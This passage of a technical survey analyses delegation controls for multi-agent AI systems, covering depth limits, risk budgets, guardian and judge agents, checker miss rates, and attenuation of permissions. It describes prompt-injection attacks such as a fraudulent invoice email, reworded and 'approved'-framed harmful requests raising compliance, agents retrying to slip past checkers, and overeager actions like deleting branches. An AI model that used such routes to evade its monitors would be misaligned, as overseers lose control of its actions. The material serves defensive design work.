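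Opponents of any control on delegation argued that a ban doesn't work, because a person who may use a permission but not pass it on can still lend out the private key or run a service that signs whatever the intended delegate sends. A ban might even make security worse by encouraging people to share keys.

Supporters of a yes/no flag gave the example of the US Commerce Department, which might let manufacturers declare their own cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would not let a manufacturer pass the permission on. Those who preferred an integer depth limit wanted to stop a permission from spreading too far.

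The original design used an integer, but the group chose the flag. Ellison gives two reasons:

- Nobody could predict the right depth. A user might always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop.
- A depth limit does not control the width of the delegation tree, so it is a loose control on how far a permission spreads.

Both objections apply to agents. A subagent may find that its task needs one more specialist, and the size formula shows how much the total size depends on width. The argument against any control also applies, because an agent that cannot delegate can still act as a proxy for one that needs its authority. Ellison replied that people would value their keys too much to lend them, and that a lack of network connectivity might prevent a proxy service. Neither reply is very reassuring for agents, which are usually online and may follow instructions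 in a persuasive message.

Other systems kept a numeric depth limit. *SecPal Reference* describes a language for writing access policies in which a delegator can allow further delegation either to a fixed depth or without limit. X.509, the standard behind the certificates that identify websites, has a path-length field for certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates.

OpenBSD's *BASIC_CONSTRAINTS_new* defines the X.509 path length field as the maximum number of non-self-issued intermediate certificates that may follow in a valid chain. The website's own certificate does not count. A path length of two therefore allows three authorities in total, as Microsoft's *Using Basic Constraints* (2003) explains. The third can still issue a certificate to a website, so a limit of two permits three steps of delegation. A designer who copied a depth limit from one system to another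 could easily be off by one.

The limit counts only "non-self-issued" certificates, which leaves a larger gap. An authority can issue a certificate to itself, typically when it replaces its keys, without using up any of the permitted length. blaufish (2025), in *path length constraint*, warns that self-issued certificates can therefore bypass the limit. An authority could put its own name on a certificate for a key that somebody else holds, which comes close to the key lending that SPKI's sceptics described. An agent runtime that didn't count restarts or copies of the same agent would have a similar gap.

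Software can also get the exemption wrong. A correction to *crypto/x509* in BoringSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, fixed a case in which the library ignored the path length written in a self-issued intermediate certificate. The correction's test used a chain of five certificates that the library should have rejected as too long.

### Restricting the shape of a chain

An integer depth limit applies equally to all chains of the same length, even though who the agents are may matter more than how many there are. In *Constrained Delegation* (2002), Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi proposed controlling who may appear at each position in a chain. In their example, organisation A hires organisation B to manage access to A's confidential documents. B should be able to give members of A access without being able to read the documents itself.

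Each certificate carries a pattern. If A, B and C are groups, the pattern AB\*C permits a chain of one member of A, then any number of members of B (including none), then one member of C. Only the last person in the chain can use the permission. A delegator may narrow the rest of the pattern but not widen it.

At each step, a central server checks that the delegator fits the first position of the pattern they received, then deletes that position. It accepts the new certificate only if its pattern fits within the remaining pattern and its permission is no broader than the delegator's own. Bandmann and colleagues prove that anyone who obtains a permission got it through a chain that satisfies every certificate in it. They leave revocation and enforcement to other work.

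Depth limits are a special case. An extension of the notation lets B^[1,3] stand for one to three members of B. A designer of an agent system could require a planner, then one to three coders, then a tester, and allow only the tester to release the code.

The invoice attack would pass such a check, because a company must allow a chain from the orchestrator to the finance agent to get its invoices paid. Bandmann and colleagues also allow conditions on outside facts, such as access to supplies only during an emergency. Requiring that the user has asked for a payment would block the attack. But that condition, rather than the check on the chain, would then provide the protection, and some trusted software would need to know what the user had asked for.

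### Whether authority leaks with depth

Even a shallow depth limit doesn't keep authority from leaking, because a leak can happen in a single delegation step. The limit does cap the number of agents in a chain, and *Bounded Agents* argues that each of them is an attack surface.

In Claude Code, the person who defines a subagent can connect it to an outside tool server that the main conversation cannot use. Anthropic recommends this to keep tool descriptions from filling up the main conversation's context, but it gives the subagent at depth 1 authority that its parent lacks. Before version 2.1.238, Claude Code loaded such servers from a project's files without checking whether the user trusted the folder. OpenClaw lets every subagent fall back on a shared set of login credentials and has no setting to isolate an agent from them. Lowering the depth limit to 1 would change neither arrangement.

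Authority can also move up the tree. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission for an action, the user sees a prompt in the main session. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, the grant covers the main conversation too.

Each handover is another opportunity for a mistake, so the risk depends on the number of handovers rather than their depth. Suppose each handover independently has a 2% chance of passing on too much authority. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 6% for a chain of three handovers and about 10% for a chain of five. A full tree with five children per agent and a depth of 3 has 155 handovers, which raises the chance to about 96%. An orchestrator that starts 155 subagents directly has the same chance at a depth of 1.

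### Whether instructions get lost

A better argument for shallow limits is that instructions get lost as agents pass them on. Except in a fork, a Claude Code subagent gets its parent's summary of the task instead of the parent's conversation. If it delegates further, it writes a new summary based on that one.

If each handover preserves 95% of the relevant instructions and the losses are independent, about 86% would remain after three handovers and 77% after five. Agents also summarize results on the way back. In OpenClaw, each parent combines its children's results before reporting to the agent above. If those summaries also preserve 95%, a round trip to depth 3 would preserve about 74% of the content, and one to depth 5 about 60%.

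The 95% figure is an assumption. The failures that *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* traced to incomplete requests suggest handovers lose information, but they do not show that the loss compounds at a steady rate. The losses may not be independent either. A later agent could recover a missing detail from a file, or build on an earlier agent's misunderstanding and make it worse.

A system can also pass some instructions to subagents directly instead of through summaries. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's standing instruction files, at any depth. In non-interactive use, an administrator can add the same text to the system prompt of every subagent except forks. *LCM* instead stores every original message so that subagents can look up the full text behind a summary, though they may not do so. A fork avoids the loss by copying the parent's whole conversation, including any hostile text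 the parent has read.

Losing an instruction leads to privilege escalation mainly when the instruction was a restriction. In the invoice case, one handover was enough to lose the restriction.

### Handing over less than the whole task

*LCM* rejects fixed depth limits and instead tries to end delegation by making the task smaller each time it is delegated. Before a subagent can start another, it must declare which part of its work it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it cannot name anything it will keep, the software rejects the call and tells the subagent to do the work directly.

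The rule does not apply to the first agent, which has no parent, or to read-only exploration agents, which cannot start subagents. It also exempts an agent that splits its work into independent parallel tasks, because siblings do not form a chain.

The advantage is that depth can vary with the task. If agents keep halving a batch of 1,000 files until each agent has one file, the tree has ten levels below the first agent. A limit of 3 or 5 would stop this legitimate work. SPKI dropped its integer depth limit because of the same difficulty in predicting how deep delegation needs to go.

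*LCM* claims that its rule guarantees that delegation will end, because every nested delegation strictly reduces the caller's responsibility. The proof works if software measures responsibility in whole units. If each agent must hand over at least one fewer file than it received, a chain that starts with n files has at most n steps. But agents describe their tasks in words, and a strict reduction at each step does not guarantee an end if the reductions can become arbitrarily small, just as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 keeps falling without reaching zero. An agent could keep only "check the final answer" and delegate the rest, and each subagent could do the same.

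The exemption for parallel work leaves another gap, since a sibling can split its own task again. *LCM*'s tool for processing lists allows this, but the paper reports that the tool has not recursed endlessly in use, probably because each level works on something smaller. The paper also reports no runaway delegation in its evaluation on a benchmark of long documents. This is encouraging for ordinary work, but the evaluation did not include deliberate attempts to make the agents recurse. Adding a numeric depth limit as a backstop to the rule would have little downside.

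The rule doesn't restrict authority. Paying one invoice is a strictly smaller task than handling the whole inbox, so the orchestrator could delegate the payment and truthfully declare that it was keeping the summary.

### Charging for dangerous actions

A tree of agents that can only read a disposable copy of some files may waste money, but it cannot leak a password or deploy bad code. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) therefore proposes progressive risk vesting, which limits the moments at which an agent gains a dangerous capability and leaves the number of agents to a separate computing budget.

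The designer first defines the catastrophe to prevent. Agents start in a sandbox, where outside controls make that catastrophe impossible. When an agent asks to take an action that could cause it, such as deploying code or executing a bank transfer, software called the governor approves or rejects the request. Wang calls each approved request an activation. The agents that receive authority form an authority tree inside the larger tree of sandboxed agents.

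The whole run has a risk budget δ. Before approving activation i, the governor needs an upper bound a_i on the probability that it causes the catastrophe. If H_i is that event and F_{i−1} is everything the governor knows beforehand, the requirement is

P(H_i | F_{i−1}) ≤ a_i.

The governor subtracts a_i from the budget for each request it approves and rejects any request that would exceed the remaining budget, which then stays unchanged. The budget may be divided among branches but not copied. Retrying an approved action requires another approval and another subtraction. A budget of 5% therefore covers five activations at 1% each, however many agents the system started.

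Wang proves that the probability of at least one catastrophe is then at most δ. This probability is no greater than the sum of the probabilities of the individual catastrophes, and that sum is at most the expected total of the charges, which never exceeds δ. The proof does not require a depth limit or assume that the agents fail independently.

The risk bounds must be valid, and selection can make them invalid. Suppose half of the candidate actions are harmless and the other half each have a 2% chance of causing harm. A monitor that assigns a 1% risk to every candidate is right on average. But if the parent agent tends to forward the difficult or suspicious cases, the actions that reach the governor may all come from the risky half, in which case their true risk is 2%. A deep tree can repeat this filtering at every level. The bound therefore has to account for whatever information led an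 agent to select the action.

#### When authority spreads faster than it dies out

Wang also models what happens without a budget. Each agent with authority creates an average of m sandboxed candidates, and each candidate gains authority with probability s, so each agent with authority has an average of R = ms children with authority. Each agent with authority independently causes a catastrophe with probability p.

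Let h be the probability that an unlimited tree causes no catastrophe. If the number of candidates follows a Poisson distribution, h is the largest solution between 0 and 1 of

h = (1 − p)e^{R(h−1)}.

The factor 1 − p is the chance that the first agent causes no harm, and the exponential is the chance that none of its children's subtrees causes harm.

| Average children with authority, R | Chance of catastrophe at p = 0.5% | At p = 0.001% |
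|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Below R = 1, chains of authority tend to die out, and making each agent safer reduces the total risk in proportion. Above R = 1, the tree has a substantial chance of growing forever, in which case even a tiny risk per agent eventually leads to a catastrophe. An agent can create three candidates on average and keep R below 1 if fewer than a third of them gain authority.

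A depth limit reduces this risk by preventing an infinite tree. Applying Wang's equation one level at a time with R = 1.4 and p = 0.5% gives a risk of about 3.4% at a limit of 3 and 7.5% at a limit of 5, compared with 51.86% for an unlimited tree. The risk still depends on width. In a full tree with five children per agent and a depth of 3, it would be about 54% if all 156 agents had authority and about 2% if only four did. Wang notes that a finite depth does not guarantee any particular level of risk.

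The model assumes that agents fail independently, which is doubtful when they all run on the same language model. If a shared defect has probability γ and always causes a catastrophe, the total risk is at least γ, however safe each agent is otherwise.

#### What the simulation found

Wang's other numerical study compares two rules for charging risk, one that charges when an agent starts and one that charges when it acts. In each of 200,000 simulated episodes, a parent creates n candidates, sees a noisy score for each and activates the highest-scoring one. The risk budget is 5% and each charge is 1%. Each candidate also has a small computing cost.

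Charging at the start allows at most five candidates, and five worked best. With charges only at activation, the best number was 14. Wang chose these numbers on half of the episodes and tested them on the other half. After subtracting computing costs, the average value was 0.737 with charges at activation, 5.75% higher than the 0.697 with charges at the start.

The gain follows largely from the set-up, because only one of the two rules forbids the parent from looking at a sixth candidate. Neither study used a language model, and Wang says the results do not estimate the safety of deployed agents. Wang suggests testing the method on coding and banking tasks but reports no such test.

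The method also doesn't provide a way to obtain a valid bound for a real action. In the invoice case, the governor would have to estimate the chance that the payment is unauthorised, given all its information, including the email. A correct estimate would be high enough to block the payment, but a learned monitor that treated the email as true might produce an estimate close to zero.

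## Guardian agents that cannot delegate

A guardian agent that cannot delegate must reach every verdict itself, but its verdicts can still be wrong, and other agents may never request them.

### What the rule covers

A guardian that cannot delegate has no outgoing arrows in the delegation graph. To enforce this, software has to stop the guardian from starting a subagent, calling a running agent, sending a message that its recipient would treat as a task, or launching another agent program from a command line. The guardian can still return a verdict, because returning a result is not delegation.

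It is easy to credit a terminal guardian with more than this. Three further properties sound similar but need separate arrangements:

- The guardian cannot act on the world. Without a delegation tool it might still hold a payment tool, and an attacker who fooled it could have it make the payment directly.
- Nobody can bypass the guardian. This depends on whether every route to the protected action passes through its check, and on whether another agent can shut it down.
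- Nobody can deceive the guardian. This depends on the evidence it sees and how it judges that evidence. An agent with no tools at all can still believe a lie.

The ban on delegation neither implies any of these nor follows from them. Breukelman, an engineer, describes a personal AI system whose top agent starts other agents and judges their work but cannot write code, change files or run commands. This agent cannot act directly on the world, yet it delegates more than any other agent in the system.

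### The argument for keeping the verdict in one place

The case for terminal guardians runs roughly as follows.

1. A verdict is a form of authority. If a payment goes ahead only when the guardian approves it, the power to approve is part of the power to pay.
2. A guardian that can delegate can pass its verdict to an agent that is easier to fool, or to one that the attacker already controls.
3. The check then protects the user only as well as that other agent does.

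So the verdict should stay with the agent that the designer chose for it.

A verdict is most clearly a form of authority when it replaces a person's permission. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that replaces the user in reviewing requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to cross its sandbox boundary. Anthropic describes Claude Code's auto mode as delegating approvals to model-based classifiers. In both products, a model's approval lets the action run.

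The point is weaker where a guardian can only say no. In *L3M*, a reviewer's approval cannot give an agent a permission it lacks, so a wrong approval leaves the agent with the powers it already had. (Those powers may include irreversible actions, so the verdict still matters.)

One can also object that a guardian could be allowed to delegate some work as long as it reaches the verdict itself. Breukelman's top agent starts agents freely but must judge their results itself, because handing that judgement to another agent would create a "recursive accountability problem", presumably meaning that someone would then have to judge the judge. Software could enforce this narrower rule by accepting only approvals that carry the guardian's signature. But the guardian could still ask another agent "is this safe?", copy the answer and sign it, and the approval would pass the signature check even though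 the other agent had made the decision. Removing the guardian's outgoing arrows prevents this.

How the system combines the two agents' decisions determines whether the second agent weakens the check. Let g be true when the guardian would approve a request, and h be true when the other agent would.

- If the other agent's answer replaces the guardian's, the system approves when h is true, and it makes all of h's mistakes.
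- If either approval is enough, the system approves when g or h is true. A bad request passes if it fools either of them.
- If the system needs both approvals, it approves nothing that the guardian alone would have refused, provided the guardian forms its view without relying on the other agent.

The argument therefore counts against delegating a verdict, but not against adding a second checker with its own veto. Ordinary software can consult both checkers without either calling the other, so the guardian still does not need to delegate.

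Barring a guardian from delegating has two other, more practical benefits. When only one agent could have reached a verdict, an investigator knows whose prompt, model and evidence to examine. This benefit is modest, because good records can provide much the same information. The stronger benefit is that fewer components need to be trustworthy. If a guardian may delegate, a fault in any agent it can reach might produce a wrong approval. Without delegation, those agents no longer need to be trustworthy, but the guardian's own model, the software that carries out its verdict, and whatever supplies its evidence still do.

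### Judging on too little evidence

The most serious objection is that a terminal guardian may have to guess, because it cannot ask anyone else to investigate. A human auditor who doubted the overdue invoice would ask someone to look up the supplier's usual bank account.

A guardian agent that cannot delegate can still investigate if it has read-only tools. According to Vaughan (2026), Codex's reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request, and makes limited read-only checks when it needs more information. These checks take the reviewer's time and attention, but they seem adequate for many cases.

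Reading the evidence is also risky, because it may contain the attacker's text. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the classifier in auto mode does not see the results of tool calls, which keeps text planted in files and web pages away from it. Such a checker could still stop the invoice payment if the user had asked only for a summary. But if the user had asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, the checker could not tell the supplier's real account from the fraudulent one.

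*L3M* describes a pattern that reduces this conflict, and it depends on delegation. A small program gives a web page to a new subagent that has no permissions, asks it a fixed question, and reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". The agent that started the program sees only that word. The page can hijack the subagent, but each call gives it at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent that acts. (It can still cause a wrong answer.)

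A strictly terminal guardian could not start such a reader. The designer could keep the guardian terminal by having ordinary software start the reader before every review and pass its answer to the guardian, but this works only for questions the designer anticipated. If a case raises a new question, the guardian has to refuse, guess, or rely on information from the agent whose request it is judging. This is the rule's real drawback, and it matters more when requests are more varied.

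### Checkers in existing designs

The judge in *L3M* comes closest to a pure terminal guardian. It reviews tool calls that the system cannot undo and whose reach is not limited by a permission token. The judge is a language model that reads the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's stated reason, then answers "safe" or "wild". It has no tools, and the software ignores any tool call in its reply, so it can neither delegate nor act. If the judge gives no verdict or cannot be reached, the software treats the call as "wild".

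The agent that proposed the call can then keep it, withdraw it or choose another method. If it keeps a call the judge considers wild, it sends a defence and the judge answers again. A human settles any remaining disagreement, or sets an answer beforehand for unattended sessions. *L3M* proves that these calls cannot skip review under the default settings. It also states that "review is defence in depth, not a boundary", since a user can switch review off and the judge can be wrong.

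The developers measured the judge on 37 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 doing the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewing its shell commands. The first verdict was "safe" about two thirds of the time. When it was not, and the agent defended its command, the second verdict was "safe" about nine times in ten. Agents switched to a less risky tool in about 6% of reviewed calls and withdrew about 2% of them. Another 2.4% ended in a disagreement for a human to settle.

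The defences could have succeeded so often because agents supplied evidence the judge lacked, or because the judge gave way to persuasion. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because it used ordinary tasks and did not count how many dangerous commands the judge let through. *L3M* acknowledges that an agent's stated reason can leave out where a value came from or what private data a request contains.

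Other designs divide the evidence between several checkers. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system in which a Composer produces drafts, a Corroborator compares them with the sources, and a Critic judges them without seeing the sources. The Critic has no function for retrieving source documents, so no instruction can make it consult them. Waites restricts the Critic in this way because a reader who knows the evidence exists may fail to notice that the draft never presents it.

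Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, and successful projects took 4.3 rounds on average. When Waites set the system an impossible task, it went from attempting fabrication to refusing and proposing alternatives over five rounds. These results are observational, with no comparison group, and every agent used the same family of models. The 52% is also based on the Corroborator's own verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often those verdicts were right.

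Dividing the evidence between checkers would suit the invoice case. One checker could see the user's request and the proposed payment but not the email, while another compared the account number with the company's supplier records. Both would have to approve the payment, and a persuasive email could reach at most one of them.

Calling an agent a verifier does not guarantee any of this. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes additions to a widely used guide to security threats. It distinguishes a verifier, which only evaluates other agents' output, from a refiner, which changes it. In one of its scenarios, a verifier starts carrying out tasks because it inherited permissions to do so. In another, a planner forces a task through despite the verifier's objections, and in a third, an executor's confident wording sways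 the verifier. The paper presents these as possible failures and does not measure how often they happen.

### A guardian that is not a language model

*SentinelAgent* gives most of the guardian's job to ordinary software. Its Delegation Authority Service approves each delegation, signs the token that authorises it, and intercepts the agents' calls to outside services. The service enforces six deterministic properties:

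- Authority narrowing: this is attenuation under another name.
- Policy preservation: every policy that applied to the original request applies at each later step.
- Forensic reconstructibility: the service can recover the full delegation chain behind any action.
- Cascade containment: when the service detects a violation, it revokes the token and all tokens that descend from it. High-risk tools need approval for each call, so they stop at once, while medium-risk tools may continue until the agent next checks in.
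- Scope-action conformance: an agent can make only the calls on a list that the service derives from its permissions.
- Output schema conformance: an agent's output may carry only permitted type labels, such as "summary".

These guarantees hold if the service works as designed. A model checker explored about 2.7 million states of a formal description of the service and found no violations. This is evidence more about the design than the code.

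The seventh property, intent preservation, is probabilistic. It holds when a subtask still serves the user's original goal. The service filters for suspicious keywords, has a small language model classify whether the subtask contradicts the goal, and then overrides some likely false alarms. The small model only classifies text and does not follow instructions in it, so injected text can mislead the classification but cannot take control of the service.

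*SentinelAgent* gives two reasons why no deterministic check of intent is feasible. One is an analogy with Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *SentinelAgent* does not claim that the theorem formally applies to task descriptions, which are not programs.

The other reason is a set of eight descriptions that each fit both an innocent and a harmful purpose. For example, "Review historical decision patterns for consistency" could mean quality control or an attempt to reverse-engineer the approval criteria. Any fixed rule that uses only this sentence must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. This is convincing, but it has little to do with determinism, because a human who saw only the sentence couldn't tell the two cases apart either. The examples show that the description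 alone holds too little evidence, and a deterministic rule that also used the user's role or the data involved might do better.

The tests used 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests:

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent check, without special training | 13.3% |
| List of permitted calls | 86.7% |
| Permitted output labels | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls and output labels | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

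None of these combinations blocked a legitimate request. The fixed lists would have caught every attack that the intent check caught, although the intent check stopped 20 of them earlier. Training its language model on 190 government examples raised detection from 1.7% to 88.3% in cross-validation. But the intent check alone caught only 13% of carefully paraphrased attacks.

*SentinelAgent* uses its own benchmark, with attack types chosen so that at least one of its checks could catch each of them. The 100% result therefore shows mainly that the software enforces its lists. If an agent is allowed to make payments for its task, checking calls against the permitted list does not separate good payments from bad ones. All seven properties also depend on one service, so an attacker who compromised it would defeat them all.

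### Instructions that claim prior approval

An approval can influence later agents even if no guardian gave it. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's instructions say that a planner "has validated and approved the following task".

The researchers wrote 30 harmful requests, each in two versions, one explicit and one that resembled routine work. Four executor models received the requests by five routes, with three trials of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the planner for three executors, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for the fourth, Claude. Another model judged whether each response performed the harmful task or gave detailed instructions for it. The table shows the share of responses that did.

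| Route to the executor | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, direct | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded request, direct | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Reworded, through a planner | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Explicit, through a planner, labelled approved | 31.1% | 1.1% | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Reworded, through a planner, labelled approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |

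Comparing the third and fifth rows isolates the effect of the approval label as far as the design allows. Compliance rose by 11 percentage points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, barely changed for GPT-4o-mini, and fell by 17 for Claude. None of the study's 12 main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the same model served as planner and executor, the label raised compliance by 18 to 23 points for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after correction.

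A single sentence in the executor's instructions could change its behaviour substantially. An instruction to evaluate the task independently cut compliance from 60% to 13% for GPT and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. A neutral instruction raised it to 70% for GPT and lowered it to 47% for DeepSeek. The results therefore do not support a general rule that approval labels make agents compliant.

Liu and colleagues also found that the planner protected the GPT executor mostly by refusing requests. The executor complied 6.3% of the time when the planner refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner produced steps, compared with 64.4% for reworded requests sent directly to the executor. Liu and colleagues suggest that the steps can make a task more dangerous. But the planner had probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, leaving those the executor was more likely to accept anyway.

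All of the rates depend on which model judges the outputs. One judge model rated 47.7% of the GPT outputs as compliant, while another rated 19.5% of them as compliant. The executors had no tools, so the study measured willingness to comply rather than completed harm.

A guardian's approval should probably be a record that software checks, as in *L3M*, where the software reads the verdict and runs or blocks the call. A sentence in a prompt is less reliable, because anyone who can write to the prompt can claim approval. If a second checker reviews the same request, it should not have access to the first one's approval.

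### How often model-based checkers miss

Checkers of this kind are already in wide use. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the new default for most subscription plans. gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for auto mode's two-stage checker, in which a fast filter examines each action and a slower model reconsiders only those it flags.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
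|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes on its own initiative that the user did not intend, such as deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives the same figures for the two stages together.

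The second stage could only add misses, and it did, because the slower model can clear a flagged action but never sees an action that the filter passed. Either stage can therefore approve a bad request. The slower model wrongly cleared about one in nine of the overeager actions that the filter had caught, but it also reduced wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000. The 17% is also imprecise, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

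Human reviewers may do much worse than the classifier. Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode did far worse in an outside test, missing 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous system-administration scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many risky actions never reached the classifier at all. If the 81% includes those, part of it reflects where the classifier is placed rather than how accurate it is. Ambiguous cases are also harder by design. Auto mode's miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% suggest that no single figure describes a checker's performance across different sets of cases.

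OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it sees, and that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. The approval rate doesn't measure how often the reviewer is wrong, because if 1% of requests were bad, a reviewer that blocked exactly those and one that blocked a different 1% would both approve 99%. OpenAI tests safety separately, and uses some synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

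### Repeated attempts

Even a fairly accurate checker offers limited protection against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose a checker misses 5% of bad requests and an agent submits 20 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. At the 17% miss rate for overeager actions, it would be about 98%.

The misses may well not be independent. If the 20 requests are identical and the checker always gives the same answer to the same request, then either all of them pass or none do, and the chance is only 5%. More generally, let Q be the checker's miss rate for the kind of request that the agent keeps making. If Q is the same on every attempt and averages 5% over all kinds of request, the chance of at least one miss is

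1 − E[(1 − Q)²⁰],

where E is the average over kinds of request. This is never more than 64%, because (1 − q)²⁰ is a convex function of q. The expected number of misses is one in every case. Correlated misses are therefore less likely to happen at all, but they come in larger numbers when they do.

Dependence can also help the attacker. When a refusal includes reasons, the agent learns what to change. This is useful when the agent is honest, and Claw Times reports that Codex found a safer method after more than half of the reviewer's rejections. But a misled agent can use the same reasons to make a bad request look better. If the miss rate rose by one percentage point with each attempt, from 5% to 24%, the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts would be about 96%.

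Limiting the number of refusals before a run is stopped helps more than slightly improving the guardian's accuracy. OpenAI stops a Codex run after repeated refusals. If the guardian's miss rate is a constant and independent 5%, a limit of three refusals reduces the chance of a bad request getting through from 64% to about 14%. All the agents working on a task have to share one count of refusals, just as they have to share a spending budget.

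## Narrowing authority at every hop

In attenuation, a reference monitor works out what the new agent may do at every hop (delegation step) and never lets it exceed what the delegating agent had. This requires checking whether one set of permissions fits inside another, which ordinary software can do without error, whereas a guardian can misjudge a request. Under a few conditions, attenuation completely stops authority amplification in chains of any length. It does not stop an agent from misusing authority it was meant to have.

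### The rule applied to the invoice

Let S₀ be the set of operations that a human makes available to a chain of agents, and let Q_i be the set that the role of the i-th agent allows. (The human is number 0 here, so the first agent, at depth 0, is number 1.) *Bounded Agents* gives each agent the overlap between its delegator's scope and its own role's scope:

S_i = S_{i−1} ∩ Q_i.

The monitor computes the overlap, so a misled orchestrator cannot delegate more authority by requesting it. A full scope also covers resources, classes of data and a list of forbidden combinations of actions. Delegation lengthens this list while narrowing the rest of the scope, because a delegate inherits every prohibition.

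In the invoice case, the user may read the inbox, look up invoices and pay them. Suppose the orchestrator's role covers reading and looking up, and the finance agent's role covers looking up and paying. Then

S₁ = {read inbox, look up invoices},

S₂ = S₁ ∩ {look up invoices, pay invoices} = {look up invoices}.

The orchestrator does not receive the right to pay from the user at the first hop, and the finance agent cannot regain it through its own role. When the finance agent calls the payment service, the monitor blocks the call without needing to read the email or detect the deception.

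However, the user will sometimes want an invoice paid, and the orchestrator can pass on the right to pay only if its own role includes it. Intersecting the roles then no longer removes that right, and the fraudulent email works again even when the user wanted only a summary. S₀ therefore has to depend on the task. If a request for a summary grants only reading and looking up, the payment fails whatever the roles allow.

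Someone or something has to turn the user's request into the grant S₀. In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts the session declares in advance which resources and actions the task needs, and the model cannot change the declaration. *DelegateGuard* uses a trusted component called an adapter, which has a template for each kind of task. Letting a language model write the grant after reading the email would be risky, because the attacker could then influence S₀.

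The rule also lets an agent delegate only the permissions it can use itself, so the monitor would let an orchestrator that can delegate payments make them too. The certificate patterns of Bandmann and colleagues avoid this by letting an organisation give its members access that the organisation itself does not have.

### Why authority never grows along a chain

For every k, S_k ⊆ S₀, so no agent has an operation that the human did not make available. The proof is by induction. The case k = 0 holds because S₀ ⊆ S₀. Now suppose S_{i−1} ⊆ S₀. Since S_i is the intersection of S_{i−1} with another set, S_i ⊆ S_{i−1}, and therefore S_i ⊆ S₀. The inclusion S_i ⊆ S_{i−1} also means that no agent has more authority than its delegator, so there is no amplification.

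This guarantee does not depend on k. A chain of 2,000 agents, like a chain of two, ends with no more authority than it started with, so a small depth limit does not strengthen the guarantee.

However, the proof does not show that authority shrinks. If every role is broad, an orchestrator can pass on everything it has, and the sets stay the same at every hop. *Bounded Agents* acknowledges this limit of its theorem, and its default settings apply a factor at each hop to force a decrease.

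The argument holds only if every protected action passes through the monitor. If a subagent can open its own network connection, or the payment service accepts calls that bypass the monitor, even correct sets do not restrict those actions.

It also requires every chain to be finite and to start from a human grant, because induction needs a starting point. A circle of grants like the one in the System R example may not have one. Every grant in such a circle can satisfy attenuation even though no human grant supports it.

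Here, a ban on cycles does help contain authority. If the record of grants is finite and has no cycles, tracing any grant backwards must eventually end, and the monitor can check whether it ends at a human. That check is still necessary because the trace could also end at an agent that issued itself a grant.

A depth countdown also works. In *DelegateGuard*, each grant carries a count of the remaining depth that falls with each delegation, so every chain ends, however high the count starts.

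In *Overlaying Governance*, the authorisation engine decides whether an agent may open a document by starting with the people who may open it and following their delegations outwards. Two agents that have delegated only to each other are never on such a path, so their cycle gives them no access. The evaluation relies on the underlying engine to stop, not on the paper's optional depth bound, and that engine requires rules without circular definitions. A designer who wants a depth bound of K can write out the delegation rule in K + 1 layers, but the paper leaves this out of its core model.

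Its main theorem has no depth limit either. Under the theorem, an agent has a permission on an object only if a human has that permission, a valid chain of delegations leads from that human to the agent, and the agent has an active session in a matching scope, such as the project that the object belongs to.

This is a weaker guarantee than attenuation because it compares the agent with a human, not with its immediate delegator. Under the core rules, a subagent with a session in the finance project could open finance documents even if the agent that started it had no session there. The query names the agent, the permission and the object but not the user the agent is working for, so an agent that serves two people might use one person's access for the other, making it a confused deputy. *Overlaying Governance* leaves each domain to define which scopes are narrower than others.

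The paper's experiments measured how fast checks ran on synthetic data modelled on a document store and a chat service. With up to about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The mean check time was up to 2.2 times that of the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were slow.

### What the monitor has to know

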